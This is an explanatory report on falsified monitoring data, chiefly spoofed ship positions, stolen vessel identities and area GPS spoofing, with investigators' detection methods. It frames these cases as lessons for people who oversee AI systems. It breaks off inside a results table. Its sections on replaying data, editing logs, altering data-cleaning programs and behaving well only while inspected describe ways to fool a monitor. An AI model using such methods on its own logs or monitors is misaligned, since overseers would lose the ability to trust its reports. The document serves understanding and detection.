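# Falsified sensor data: field cases and what they imply for AI oversight

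## What does it mean to falsify the data a monitor relies on?

Falsified sensor data are measurements or reports that someone has deliberately made wrong, usually because a decision depends on them. The practice occurs wherever people have to judge events they did not witness. Ships broadcast false positions, factory owners doctor emissions readings, armies set out dummy tanks for drones to film, and fraudsters make a stolen account look as if its owner were using it. The monitor is the person, or now often the program, that judges what happened from data about it. The monitored party is the ship, firm, person or AI system whose conduct the monitor judges. People who oversee AI systems are monitors too, and they work largely from logs and measurements, so the older cases are relevant to them.

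Let $s$ be the state of the world that the monitor is meant to assess, and $m$ the data it receives. The monitor has no direct access to $s$, so it makes a decision $d(m)$, which is a good decision about $s$ only as long as $m$ accurately reflects $s$. Whoever controls $m$ can therefore control the decision without changing $s$. *A guide to spoofing spotting* (2026), from the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence, describes gas carriers whose broadcasts show them calling at an Iraqi port when they are most likely loading in Iran. Such broadcasts change a compliance officer's view of the cargo without changing the cargo itself.

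Engineers write much the same thing as an equation. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which deals with sensors that count pedestrians, the true readings at time $t$ are $y(t)$ and the monitor receives

$$\tilde{y}(t) = y(t) + a(t),$$

where $a(t)$ is whatever the adversary adds. The adversary cannot touch the street itself, and can write to only a limited number of sensors, so $a(t)$ is zero for all the others. The false reading also has to remain a plausible count: a positive whole number no larger than the device can register. These restrictions give a monitor something to work with, because the untouched sensors may contradict the altered ones. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) assumes a less comfortable position. There the attacker knows the detection method and may lie low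 for a while before starting, and the defender has nothing to go on except the data that the compromised system puts out.

A monitor that expects falsification can set a higher standard, but this burdens honest parties too. The economists Perez-Richet and Skreta worked this out in 2022 for a test whose inputs the candidate can falsify with some effort; *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises the result. The best test sets its pass mark above the level that really qualifies, so even a qualified candidate has to make some effort to pass.

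(Changing $s$ is a different matter. A factory that really does run clean has true readings and nothing to hide. One that runs clean only while the inspector is there has readings that are true of that afternoon and misleading about the year, and the year is usually what the regulator wanted to know about.)

### The path from event to decision

The easiest way to see where false data can enter is to follow one reading, such as a ship's position. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. It was created to prevent collisions, but shore stations and satellites now also collect the broadcasts, and companies sell the data to people who want to know where ships have been. The position in each message normally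 comes from satellite positioning. "GPS" here refers to any such system, including Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, because an AIS message does not specify which one the ship used. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) uses the term in the same way.

The path starts with the thing observed, here the ship. A decoy falsifies the data at this point. Nobody builds a fake tanker to fool AIS, but armies build fake tanks to fool cameras, which then take accurate pictures of the wrong object.

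An attacker can also falsify data by manipulating the sensor's surroundings. A GPS receiver works out its position from faint radio signals, and a nearby transmitter can broadcast counterfeit ones that make a working receiver report the wrong position. *Sensor Security* (2022) describes similar attacks on many other devices, using sound, infrared light or magnetic fields. In one example, a magnetic field disturbs a sensor inside a solar inverter, which changes the inverter's power.

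Someone can also recalibrate, replace or bypass the sensor itself. For example, a ship's crew can make its AIS unit broadcast an invented position instead of the one from the receiver. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) treats tampering with the sensor as tedious because it requires physical access, and rates communication links and data-processing programs as easier targets. That ranking suits a hacker, but it is probably reversed for a ship's crew, who have physical access to everything on board.

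Data can also be falsified during transmission, after they leave the sensor. USGS, the US Geological Survey, defines telemetry as the collection of measurements at remote points and their automatic transmission to receiving equipment. According to *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2022), someone who intercepts a message can drop it, alter it, or hold it and send it later. Holding a message and sending it later is replay, which means presenting genuine data recorded earlier as if they were current. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *replay attack* more narrowly, as an attacker resending captured messages to gain access or pass for someone else. Replayed data have the right format and even the right noise because they are real measurements from an earlier time.

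The usual protection for data in transit is a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows which key issued the data and that the data have not changed since. NIST's definition uses the terms "origin authentication" and "data integrity" for these properties. A signature does not show that the data are true, and an old message keeps its valid signature when someone replays it. AIS messages carry no signature.

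The fifth point is the database that gathers the reports, where false data can enter without passing through any sensor or radio. Global Fishing Watch uses satellite and AIS data to track fishing. Its *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how its analysts found groups of sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, supposedly picked up by shore antennas that reach about 60 miles at most. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races. Whoever set up the races had fed the invented positions into a public site that accepts AIS data from contributors, so they appeared there alongside real traffic even though no ship at sea would have received them.

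The database keeps its reports in a log, a stored, time-ordered record of events. (NIST defines the word more narrowly, as a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks.) The obvious falsification here is to go back and edit it. A hash chain makes such edits show. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data change. In a hash chain each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the fingerprint before it, roughly

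$$Y_j = \text{hash}(Y_{j-1}, \text{entry}_j),$$

so that changing one old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who holds the whole log could of course recompute all the links. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, deal with this by sealing each entry with a secret key, deriving the next key from it and destroying the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot forge the past. They are blunt about the limit: no security measure protects the entries written after the takeover, because from then on the machine will log whatever the intruder wants.

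Last, someone can falsify the data after it is logged. Programs usually clean and summarise the logged data before the monitor evaluates it, and someone who can alter one of these programs can make it discard readings they want to hide. The monitor then receives misleading data even though the log is intact.

### Jamming, silence and honest mistakes

Spoofing means supplying false data that a monitor or receiver accepts as genuine. Jamming means drowning out a signal so that the receiver gets no usable data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on sensors, makes the same distinction between denial of service and spoofing, which yields "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements".

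Aircraft crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving GPS, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). Spoofing can take longer to detect, so EASA rates it the greater safety risk. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because no cockpit alert indicates which is happening and some side effects of jamming look like spoofing, and vice versa. EASA therefore treats both as "suspected causes", whatever the actual cause turns out to be.

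Switching a device off also leaves a gap, as jamming does, but here the monitored party makes the gap. In shipping this is "going dark". Lloyd's List Intelligence considers it the cruder trick. A ship that goes silent for days in the Black Sea on its way towards Russia will set off alarms, while one that keeps transmitting from a perfectly legitimate place may not. Silence at least leaves the monitor aware that it does not know. (It isn't always suspicious, either: nobody expects warships to broadcast AIS.)

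Data can also be false without anyone falsifying it. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, list the ways this happens in AIS. If two ships share an identity number through a configuration error, their combined track jumps back and forth between them. If a relay station rebroadcasts an old position with a new timestamp, the ship appears to sail backwards. The size of the shift helps somewhat in distinguishing error from spoofing. According to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, reflected satellite signals typically shift a position by metres, while spoofing can shift it by kilometres. But a shared identity number can produce a jump of any size.

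Park and colleagues first removed the known communication faults, then looked for several ships whose AIS data went wrong together. In about 966 million AIS messages from Korean coastal waters, they found 48 events "consistent with" spoofing and 98 "consistent with" jamming. That wording is the right strength for evidence drawn from AIS alone.

They acknowledge that their method also has a limitation. If one identity number appears in two places at once and no neighbouring ship shows the same pattern, the program classifies it as a duplicated number and discards it, because AIS data cannot distinguish that from a single spoofed ship. This is sensible for finding interference over a whole area, but it would discard the evidence needed to find a single tanker faking its position.

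A monitor can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. Suppose a trawler zigzags slowly while it waits out bad weather, and a program labels the track as fishing. Every position in the track is correct. Signatures, hash chains and better sensors would not prevent this error, because the monitor needs a better way to tell fishing from waiting.

### Who does the falsifying

The monitored party often falsifies the data itself. Shipping analysts call this first-party spoofing, and the tanker Skipper is an example. The monitored party has a clear motive and usually has physical access to the sensor.

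In other cases an outsider deceives a sensor that is working properly. Ships that sail through an area of GPS interference broadcast false positions without anyone on board intending it. Lloyd's List Intelligence says these ships are victims, and it regards the damage to AIS as a side effect of interference aimed at something else. To identify them, it checks whether nearby ships are also broadcasting false positions, since interference affects every ship in the area. This check has become more necessary over the past year because the tracks produced by interference now look more like those of ships that falsify their own positions, and an investigator who confuses the two will accuse the wrong people.

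The remaining kind of falsifier is a third party with money riding on the reading. The suspected tampering with a temperature sensor in Paris belongs here. Such a person does not run the instrument, and the instrument is not there to judge their conduct. All they need is for a number to come out above or below some line. A monitor who watches only the monitored party for signs of cheating will probably miss them. (Lloyd's List Intelligence says "third-party interference" for what an outsider does to GPS. Here "outsider" covers that case, and "third party" means somebody with a stake in the number.)

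### What counts as a documented case

A strange reading proves little by itself, because faults, interference and fraud can look alike in the data. Telling them apart requires an independent record of the same events, one that the monitored party neither writes nor controls. Radar satellites provide such a record for ships. Global Fishing Watch automatically compares radar images with AIS broadcasts and picks out ships more than 80 metres long that are repeatedly missing from the positions they broadcast.

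A case counts as documented here if a court has found falsification, an official body has stated that it occurred, or someone has compared the data with independent evidence and found them false. Any other case is labeled as a suspicion.

A Global Fishing Watch investigation of naval ships shows how falsified position data differs from genuine data. In February 2021 nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres, and the Swedish Navy confirmed to a newspaper that the positions were false. The analysts found a pattern in the messages that distinguished these tracks from real ones, searched their global database for it, and found nearly a hundred naval vessels. They had satellite images taken at the right time for 15 of them, and in each case there was no ship where the suspect track put it. They also checked the same vessels at times when their tracks looked normal, and the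 ship was always there. One of the 15, the 100-metre American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen, is missing from a radar image that plainly shows two trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long.

Those 15 are documented, and the others are suspected, some of them strongly. For example, a track from November 2020 put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad. A real incursion would probably have made the news, and the track had the same pattern as the false ones, but it was short and no satellite image coincided with it.

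The three kinds of proof are not equally good. Official statements often come from a body with an interest in the matter, such as a navy reporting where its own ships were, so their reliability depends on who made them and whether other evidence supports them. Proof that data are false also seldom shows who falsified them. Global Fishing Watch could show that the warships were not where the tracks put them, but it did not know how the false positions got mixed in with the real ones and could only guess at the motive.

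## How do false ship tracks get into tracking systems, and how are they exposed?

False tracks get in easily because AIS cannot check messages. Its designers in the 1990s wanted to prevent collisions, and a crew has little reason to mislead a ship that might hit theirs. *AIS Spoofing*, by Kessler and Zorri, lists four weaknesses in the protocol. Receivers accept the position in a message as correct. Messages do not include the time of transmission, so an old one looks the same as a new one. Anyone with suitable radio equipment can transmit as any ship, because nothing confirms the sender's identity. Messages are also unsigned, so a receiver cannot tell whether somebody has altered one.

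In April 2024, a chart display showed about a dozen vessels off Daytona Beach, Florida. Two were replayed tracks from early 2021, and Kessler and Zorri point out that nothing on the display distinguished them from the real vessels.

The identity details a ship broadcasts are also only as reliable as the person who entered them. Each message carries a Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number that belongs to the transmitter. Ships also broadcast their name, call sign, destination and International Maritime Organization (IMO) number, which stays with a ship for its whole working life. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, ships in the area edited their entries to advertise links to China, hoping Iran would leave them alone, according to an AFP analysis carried by TPI Media Group.

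The sender has much less control over facts outside the message, such as which antenna picked it up or whether a satellite image shows a ship at the reported position. Investigators have exposed most of the cases described here with such facts.

### A false position: the Skipper

Many of the known cases involve the shadow fleet, a loose group of older tankers with unclear owners that carry sanctioned oil. On 10 December 2025, US forces boarded one of them, the Skipper, in the Caribbean. The US had sanctioned the ship three years earlier, when it was called Adisa, and alleges that it carried oil to benefit Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

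SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* reviews the AIS track of the tanker Skipper for 2025. The first anomaly came on the afternoon of 5 July in the Persian Gulf, when the ship's reported position jumped to an oil terminal near the Iranian town of Bidkhun and circled there for 33 minutes. SkyTruth, an environmental group that works with satellite images, attributes this to outside GPS interference, which can shift the reported positions of every ship in an area, rather than to the crew. A few hours later the track began to show movements that no real ship would make, and SkyTruth thinks the operators were probably responsible for these. At 02:39 UTC on 6 July the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the Skipper's reported position. Its images showed no ship there, although a ship 333 metres long should show up clearly.

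The false track continued until 9 July and led towards Iraqi waters in the north-west of the Gulf. TankerTrackers.com, a firm that identifies tankers in satellite images, told SkyTruth that the Skipper was at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July.

The two observations prove different things. Radar images of this type show little more than a ship's rough dimensions, so they can establish that a large ship is absent but are weak evidence of which ship is present. To identify a ship, analysts need sharper pictures and something to compare them with. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* describes how TankerTrackers photographed and traced thousands of tankers and built a visual search engine from the results. The evidence for the hours between the two observations is the unnatural shape of the track, which is presumably why SkyTruth uses the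 word "likely" when it says who did it.

Written records, like satellites, can expose false ship tracks. Analysts at Kpler, a company that tracks commodity cargoes, found that the Skipper had repeatedly transmitted positions at Iraq's Basrah Oil Terminal. The terminal's logs, which don't depend on the ship's transmissions, had no record of it, according to Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela*.

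After the July loading, the Skipper sailed to China and back, broadcasting accurate positions, then went around South Africa to the north coast of South America. From 27 October to 8 December, AIS showed it apparently adrift in Guyana's waters. ABC News (2025) verified more than a dozen satellite images that placed it about 550 miles away, off Barcelona, Venezuela. Images from 14 and 18 November show it at Venezuela's Jose oil terminal. Kpler estimated that it had loaded at least 1.1 million barrels of crude there by 16 November, and US prosecutors put the final cargo at about 1.8 million.

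Accounts differ on what the ship was transmitting while it loaded. SkyTruth reports that it was broadcasting a position off Guyana on 18 November. According to BBC Verify's findings, as reported by Kaieteur News (2025), the Skipper last declared its position on 7 November, then disappeared from tracking sites until 10 December, after the US raid. Tracking services do not all collect the same messages, and some may discard positions they distrust, so both accounts could be accurate for different databases. The satellite pictures from Jose establish where the ship was, but not whether its operators were sending false data that day or none.

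The Skipper was already on the US sanctions list, and a false position could not take it off, but it could hide where the oil came from. That matters to a buyer or a port that wants to avoid Iranian crude, or at least to be able to claim that it tried. Kpler considers that the cargo the Skipper delivered to China was "falsely declared" there. US prosecutors say that the ship loaded more than seven million barrels of Iranian crude over two years, so somebody probably gained a good deal, though it is hard to say who. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026) traced the ownership from a Marshall Islands company to one in the Seychelles, with an address in Nigeria.

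### What the antennas reveal

When a radar image shows no ship at the reported position, investigators can narrow down the ship's real location by checking which antenna received its signal, as Global Fishing Watch (2023) showed with four tankers in the Black Sea.

Between January and May 2023, four ships, each roughly 180 metres long, broadcast positions in the western Black Sea, near Bulgaria and Romania. Radar repeatedly failed to find them there, and one, the Tivy Gold, was missing from eleven separate images. Analysts then looked at which shore stations had picked up the signals. About 99% of AIS messages reach an antenna from within 50 nautical miles, yet a station in the Kerch Strait was receiving two of the ships, the Ginza and the Tivy Gold, when their broadcast positions were 400 miles away. A third, the Loura B, was picked up through Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the eastern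 side of the sea. Whoever falsified the positions had changed the coordinates in the messages, but the signals still came from the ships' real locations.

That left only a few docks and anchorages to search. In pictures taken between 9 and 11 February, the analysts found a ship closely resembling the Ginza at a dock in the Russian port of Taman, with no AIS signal of its own. The track of the Tivy Gold more or less confirmed the method by accident. On 25 March it jumped 400 miles from a line of false positions off Bulgaria to the dock at Taman, showed apparently genuine positions there for two days, and then jumped back to the false line. Outsiders don't know why, but Global Fishing Watch suggests a lapse in the spoofing software or an order from the port.

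The evidence that the tracks were false is about as strong as such evidence can be, but it doesn't show what the operators wanted to hide. The Ginza's berth at the Taman terminal handled sunflower seed oil, though the analysts first assumed that the ship had come for the oil products the terminal exports from Russia and Kazakhstan. Another of the four ships, the Katsuyama, later used the same berth with its AIS working normally and delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower seed oil to India, as port records there confirm. It had broadcast false positions for the previous month, and its activity during that time remains unknown. Russian occupiers reportedly seized Ukrainian sunflower crops, which would be a reason to hide the source of such a cargo, but nobody has established what the Ginza loaded.

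The shape of a track can also raise suspicion before anyone orders a picture. The four tankers' tracks repeated identical stretches of route and showed the ships at anchor without the slight drift of a real ship. *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (Lloyd's List Intelligence, 2026) describes two ships' tracks off Malaysia, one a perfect circle and the other running back and forth along a perfectly straight line. Such signs help investigators decide which ships to check first, but their absence is weak evidence that a track is real, since a more careful falsifier can add some irregularity. The same company reports that false tracks in the Gulf of Oman often imitate normal sailing.

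More than 50 tankers a month were falsifying their positions off Malaysia to hide ship-to-ship oil transfers. In the first half of 2025, at least 14 tankers that the US later sanctioned used fake AIS data to show visits to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair. Lloyd's List Intelligence estimates that nearly half of all voyages to that port in the AIS data were probably simulated. The company sells the tool that detects this, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its estimate is specific enough to check against the port's own records. If the estimate is right, AIS-based estimates of Iraqi trade in those months would have been badly wrong, even those made for purposes unrelated to sanctions.

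RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) reports that Russia's shadow fleet has moved from the English Channel to the waters north of Scotland and west of Ireland, and that AIS manipulation has increased there too.

### A stolen identity: the Jamal

If a ship's name alone triggers an alert, faking its position doesn't help, but its operator can broadcast another ship's identity instead. Port inspectors, insurers and sanctions-screening programs look ships up mainly by IMO number (The National, 2026), so a ship that transmits a clean number can pass automated checks that would otherwise stop it. Analysts call the impostor a zombie ship if the number belongs to a ship that is scrapped or out of use.

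The liquefied natural gas tanker Jamal went to India for scrapping in October 2025, according to Business Insight's *Zombie tankers appear in Hormuz as war fuels traffic chaos*. On 20 March 2026, three weeks into the war between Iran and the US and Israel, its IMO number appeared on AIS again. Newswav's *The zombie ships appearing in the Strait of Hormuz* reports that Kpler detected it off Dubai in the morning, then five times later that day near Iran, on the other side of the strait.

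The ship that the number belongs to had gone to the shipbreakers five months earlier, so whatever was transmitting was not the Jamal. A scrapping record was enough to show this, without a radar image. Longo, an analyst quoted in The National, says the trick works because nobody compares the physical ship with the digital record in real time.

The scrapping record cannot be used to identify the ship that was using the number. Longo's firm, Huax, had no AIS signal showing where the voyage began, so he could only presume that it started at an Iranian port.

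It is also unclear whom the false identity was meant to fool. The Week's *Did a zombie ship exit the Hormuz Strait on March 20?* (2026) notes that the ship identified itself as Japanese-flagged and that Japan was among the countries that had secured safe passage for some of their vessels. If the ship belonged to an ordinary trader trying to leave the Gulf, a Japanese identity might have protected it from Iran. But if it came from an Iranian port, as Longo presumes, it hardly needed that protection, and the false identity was more likely aimed at people who screen ships for sanctions.

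Scrapping records expose only the use of scrapped ships' IMO numbers. Lloyd's List Intelligence has also found invented numbers, numbers taken from ships still in service and, more recently, numbers of ships still under construction. An invented number should fail a lookup. A number taken from a working ship shows up in two places at once, although an honest configuration error can produce the same pattern. The number of a ship under construction is harder to detect because it is valid and the real ship has no voyages that could conflict with the false track.

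### Ships that are not there

Some false tracks have no ship behind them. The simulated yachts from the 2019 and 2020 races were fairly harmless because no crew at sea received their positions. But public tracking websites pass their data to other providers and paying subscribers, so the false positions reached people who use AIS for monitoring. Global Fishing Watch suspects that a similar simulator produced the false warship tracks its analysts found next.

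Those tracks date from 27 August 2020 to 15 July 2021. The analysts confirmed false tracks for 15 naval vessels from seven countries. The nearly 100 suspected cases were mostly in the Baltic and other northern European waters. One group of tracks showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth about 20 miles off Ireland on 17 September 2020 with five British, Dutch and Belgian warships. A satellite image from the same day shows none of the six, and photographs and news reports place them in port elsewhere. The American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen, already missing from a radar image, appeared to enter the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later it broadcast an apparently genuine position off Virginia, which was too far away for it to have reached in that time.

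How the positions got into the data is still unknown. Only shore antennas reported the suspect positions, not satellites. A satellite would probably have picked up a transmitter at sea at some point, which suggests that someone inserted the data on land, as with the yachts. However, satellites receive AIS poorly in crowded European waters, where most of the tracks were, and this weakens the inference. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, also reported a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and far out of range. But other false positions came from receivers close to the supposed ship, and from several different stations, so one bad station can't explain them all.

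The case of HMS Defender shows why false tracks are a serious problem. On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer was docked in Odessa, Ukraine, along with the Dutch frigate Evertsen. AIS showed both ships leaving port and going to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam on the Odessa waterfront showed that they had stayed in port. Kessler and Zorri observe that the track was also suspiciously straight. Four days later, the Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed waters, and Russia said that its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The Defender was broadcasting its true position at the time. Global Fishing Watch argues that if it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively, with no public record to contradict it.

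Nobody has established who made the tracks, and it is hard to say who gained from them. Kessler and Zorri suggest that the Sevastopol track might have been meant to put pressure on NATO, or to give the Russian public "proof" of NATO's aggression. Either motive would fit the confirmed and suspected tracks that show 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering waters Russia claims. Both fit less well with the suspected tracks from June 2021 that show two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. Someone testing whether such fakes would pass, or trying to make people distrust AIS in general, could have produced both sets of tracks.

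The most recent invented ship appeared in November 2026. The US had been blockading Iranian ports since July, and the Fars news agency, which is linked to the Revolutionary Guards, had just announced that Iran would send a convoy of loaded tankers to break the blockade. A supertanker called Khat Shekan ("Line Breaker" in Persian) then appeared on MarineTraffic, a public tracking site, heading out of the Gulf. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that by Monday 23 November the ship's signals suggested it had got past the US forces. No other ship had done that since the blockade resumed.

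The signal was a poor fake. The ship had no IMO number and no record of any earlier voyage, and the main commercial databases had never listed it. Its call sign belonged to the Stolt Bobcat, a chemical tanker that was in Tarragona in Spain at the time, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements, and MarineTraffic itself concluded that the signal was spoofed. Reports differ on the ship's stated destination. Bloomberg's report on gCaptain gives it as Zhoushan in China, while FleetLeaks describes an entry reading "OIL TERMINAL" that software matched to a terminal in Nigeria.

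Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) went online on the Sunday morning, a day before the track crossed the blockade line. The signal continued anyway, which suggests that whoever sent it did not much need experts to believe it. Kessler and Zorri similarly argue that, in spoofing generally, a false track that analysts will expose within days can still succeed if it only has to cause confusion for a few hours. A few hours could matter here because the US president was threatening to sink blockade runners in the strait.

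No public source attributes the signal to the Iranian government or to anyone else. Analysts told Bloomberg that Iran might be sending a message that it can complicate the oil trade. The name and timing support that reading, but they would also be the obvious choices for anyone who wanted people to think of Iran.

### Silent ships need a different check

Plenty of ships simply send nothing. In November 2026 radar and optical satellite images showed more than 14 tankers off Kharg Island, mostly with AIS switched off, according to FleetLeaks' *Iran Preparing to Break US Naval Blockade With 'Oil Tanker Caravan'* (2026). Anyone relying on AIS alone would have seen a nearly empty anchorage. (Fars spoke of dozens of loaded tankers there. The images neither confirm that number nor refute it, since "more than 14" is a minimum.)

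Analysts can use the same radar image to find both silent ships and false tracks, as Global Fishing Watch does. They find silent ships by looking for bright spots on the image with no matching AIS message, and false tracks by looking for messages with no matching bright spot. A tanker that falsifies its position should turn up in both searches, at the false position in one and at its real position, perhaps hundreds of miles away, in the other. Connecting the two results is difficult, and analysts use the antennas and the sharper pictures to do it.

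A silent ship is visible whenever a satellite passes over it, but a false position can be refuted only by an image of the right place at the right moment. Sentinel-1 covers any given spot in Europe about every other day and reliably detects only ships longer than about 50 metres, so a short false track, especially one from a small vessel, can easily be missed.

Analysts who find a silent ship still have to work out why it is silent. On 31 July 2026 the Greek-owned supertanker Kiku, loaded with crude from Qatar, switched off its AIS near Dubai. It was about to make one of the night-time crossings of Hormuz that the US military escorts, according to a CNN report reproduced in FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Flip Script on Iran* (2026). An Iranian drone had hit the ship a month earlier but failed to explode. Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, argues that going dark removes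 only the easiest public means of identifying a ship, because radar and satellites can still detect it. Sharma judges the silence by whether the owner can later prove it was for security and not for concealment. A false position is harder to excuse. Interference or a faulty AIS set can explain some false positions, but neither explains a track that shows a ship adrift off Guyana for six weeks while it is loading oil in Venezuela.

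### Sanctions enforcers and insurers

In 2023 the New York Times tracked tankers that faked their locations so they could carry oil in breach of sanctions without losing Western insurance, which depended on compliance. FlowingData's *Fake location signals from oil tankers avoiding oversight* (2023) quotes the co-founder of TankerTrackers, who put the oil involved at around $1 billion. An insurer that checked only AIS would have seen no reason to drop these tankers, even though they were breaching sanctions.

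According to Lloyd's List Intelligence, insurers may dispute or refuse a claim, or withdraw cover, when a vessel has misrepresented its identity or movements. The company advises clients to look beyond sanctions lists, and it has reprocessed 24 months of AIS data so that they can check a ship's past behaviour as well as its present position. This makes it harder for an operator to falsify one voyage and then return to legitimate business. It also makes a false accusation more expensive for a ship when interference has shifted its reported position.

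US prosecutors treat spoofing as evidence of concealment. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude* lists false locations and false flags among the ways the Skipper allegedly disguised its trade. The complaint compares the ship's AIS tracking data with satellite images and cites numerous false transmissions in 2024 and 2025, from the Persian Gulf to the Gulf of Guinea. It uses the AIS data mainly as evidence of what the operators wanted people to believe, not of where the ship was.

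Global Fishing Watch argued in 2023 that false broadcasts would probably continue until the states that register ships, and those that let them into port, explicitly require ships to broadcast their real positions. The Skipper case has not produced a ruling on false broadcasts. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington dismissed the government's claim on 4 December 2026 because it was filed in the wrong court. The government had argued that the District of Columbia was the proper place for claims over property in a foreign country, but the judge held that the high seas are not a foreign country. The government can appeal. It had already reported in July that the oil was sold.

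## What happens when someone falsifies GPS signals over a whole area?

Counterfeit GPS signals over a stretch of sea can make many ships report false positions, because each ship's AIS transmitter broadcasts whatever position its GPS receiver computes. The same signals can mislead airliners overhead, which also broadcast their positions. Tracking maps then show hundreds of ships and aircraft in places they have never been, even though their crews did not falsify anything.

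### How one antenna misleads many receivers

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver compares that time with its own clock, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so every distance is off by the same amount. With the receiver at $x$, satellite $i$ at $s_i$, clock error $b$ and speed of light $c$, the measured distance is

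$$\rho_i = |x - s_i| + c\,b.$$

There are four unknowns, three coordinates and the clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

GPS signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very faint, and most civilian ones carry no proof of their origin. A nearby transmitter can easily be stronger, and a receiver then tends to lock on to the counterfeit signal. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008. He says in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna.

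This has an odd consequence. Suppose the spoofer sends each imitation signal with the delay that a receiver at some false point $p$ would measure. All the signals then travel the same extra distance $D$ from the antenna to the ship, which measures

$$\rho_i = |p - s_i| + (c\,b + D).$$

Like the clock error, $D$ is the same for every satellite, so the receiver absorbs it into the clock term and computes $p$ as its position. Every other receiver that locks on also computes $p$, wherever it really is. If the spoofer's operator moves $p$ around a circle, all the ships appear to move around that same circle on the chart.

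The horizon limits how far a transmitter on the ground can reach. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* gives the range in kilometres as about $4.12(\sqrt{h_t} + \sqrt{h_r})$, where $h_t$ and $h_r$ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A transmitter 10 to 100 metres up can reach a ship 26 to 64 km away. By the same formula, an airliner at 11,000 metres is within line of sight of a transmitter more than 400 km away, which helps explain why interference affects so many flights.

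Jamming would generally need a much stronger transmitter than spoofing to cause comparable disruption over a large area, according to *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding interference in ship tracks

AIS data contain only reported positions, so an analyst must look for reports that no real ship could produce. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology did this worldwide for *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. The company Spire Global had gathered the data by satellite and from shore stations between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

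The team's program starts with each ship on its own. Ships are heavy and change speed slowly, so over a few minutes a ship should carry on much as before. If it is at position $r$ with velocity $v$, the program predicts that after a time $\Delta t$ it will be at

$$\hat{r} = r + v\,\Delta t.$$

A Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, makes this prediction and corrects it with each new report, allowing for noise in both. If more than seven minutes pass between messages, the filter restarts, because errors build up quickly without new data.

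The program flags a report if the reported position is more than 5 km from the predicted one, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land. Large cargo ships sail well below 30 knots, and even fast patrol boats usually reach only 35 to 45 knots. Ordinary GPS errors are a few hundred metres at most, so 5 km leaves a wide margin.

For example, a ship sailing at 15 knots (about 27.8 km/h) should move about 1.4 km in three minutes. If its next report, three minutes later, is 20 km from the last one, the implied speed is 400 km/h, or about 216 knots. The reported position is also at least 18.6 km from the predicted one, so the report breaks both limits.

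A single report like this proves little, since one garbled message could produce it. The program therefore records an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous. With one report a minute, that means 21 out of 30. The episode ends after two hours without an anomaly. This rule is probably better at catching tracks that keep jumping. A ship whose position jumps once and then stays at a false point out at sea might break the limits for only a few minutes, until the filter settles on the new position.

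The program then compares ships. For each episode, it draws a line from the last good position before the trouble to the first good one after it. It finds where lines from different ships cross and groups crossings within about 50 km of each other, a distance chosen to match the reach of a ground transmitter. It discards ships whose anomalies never coincide with another ship's. Groups that recur over time count as hotspots.

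### Thirty-one hotspots

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, adding up to more than 31,000 hours. Most were short, with a median of 40 minutes, and just over half of the affected ships had only one. About 8% had twenty or more. The episodes formed 31 hotspots, which the team graded by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence of spoofing | Hotspots | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern, with outside confirmation | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Hormuz, East Asian seas |
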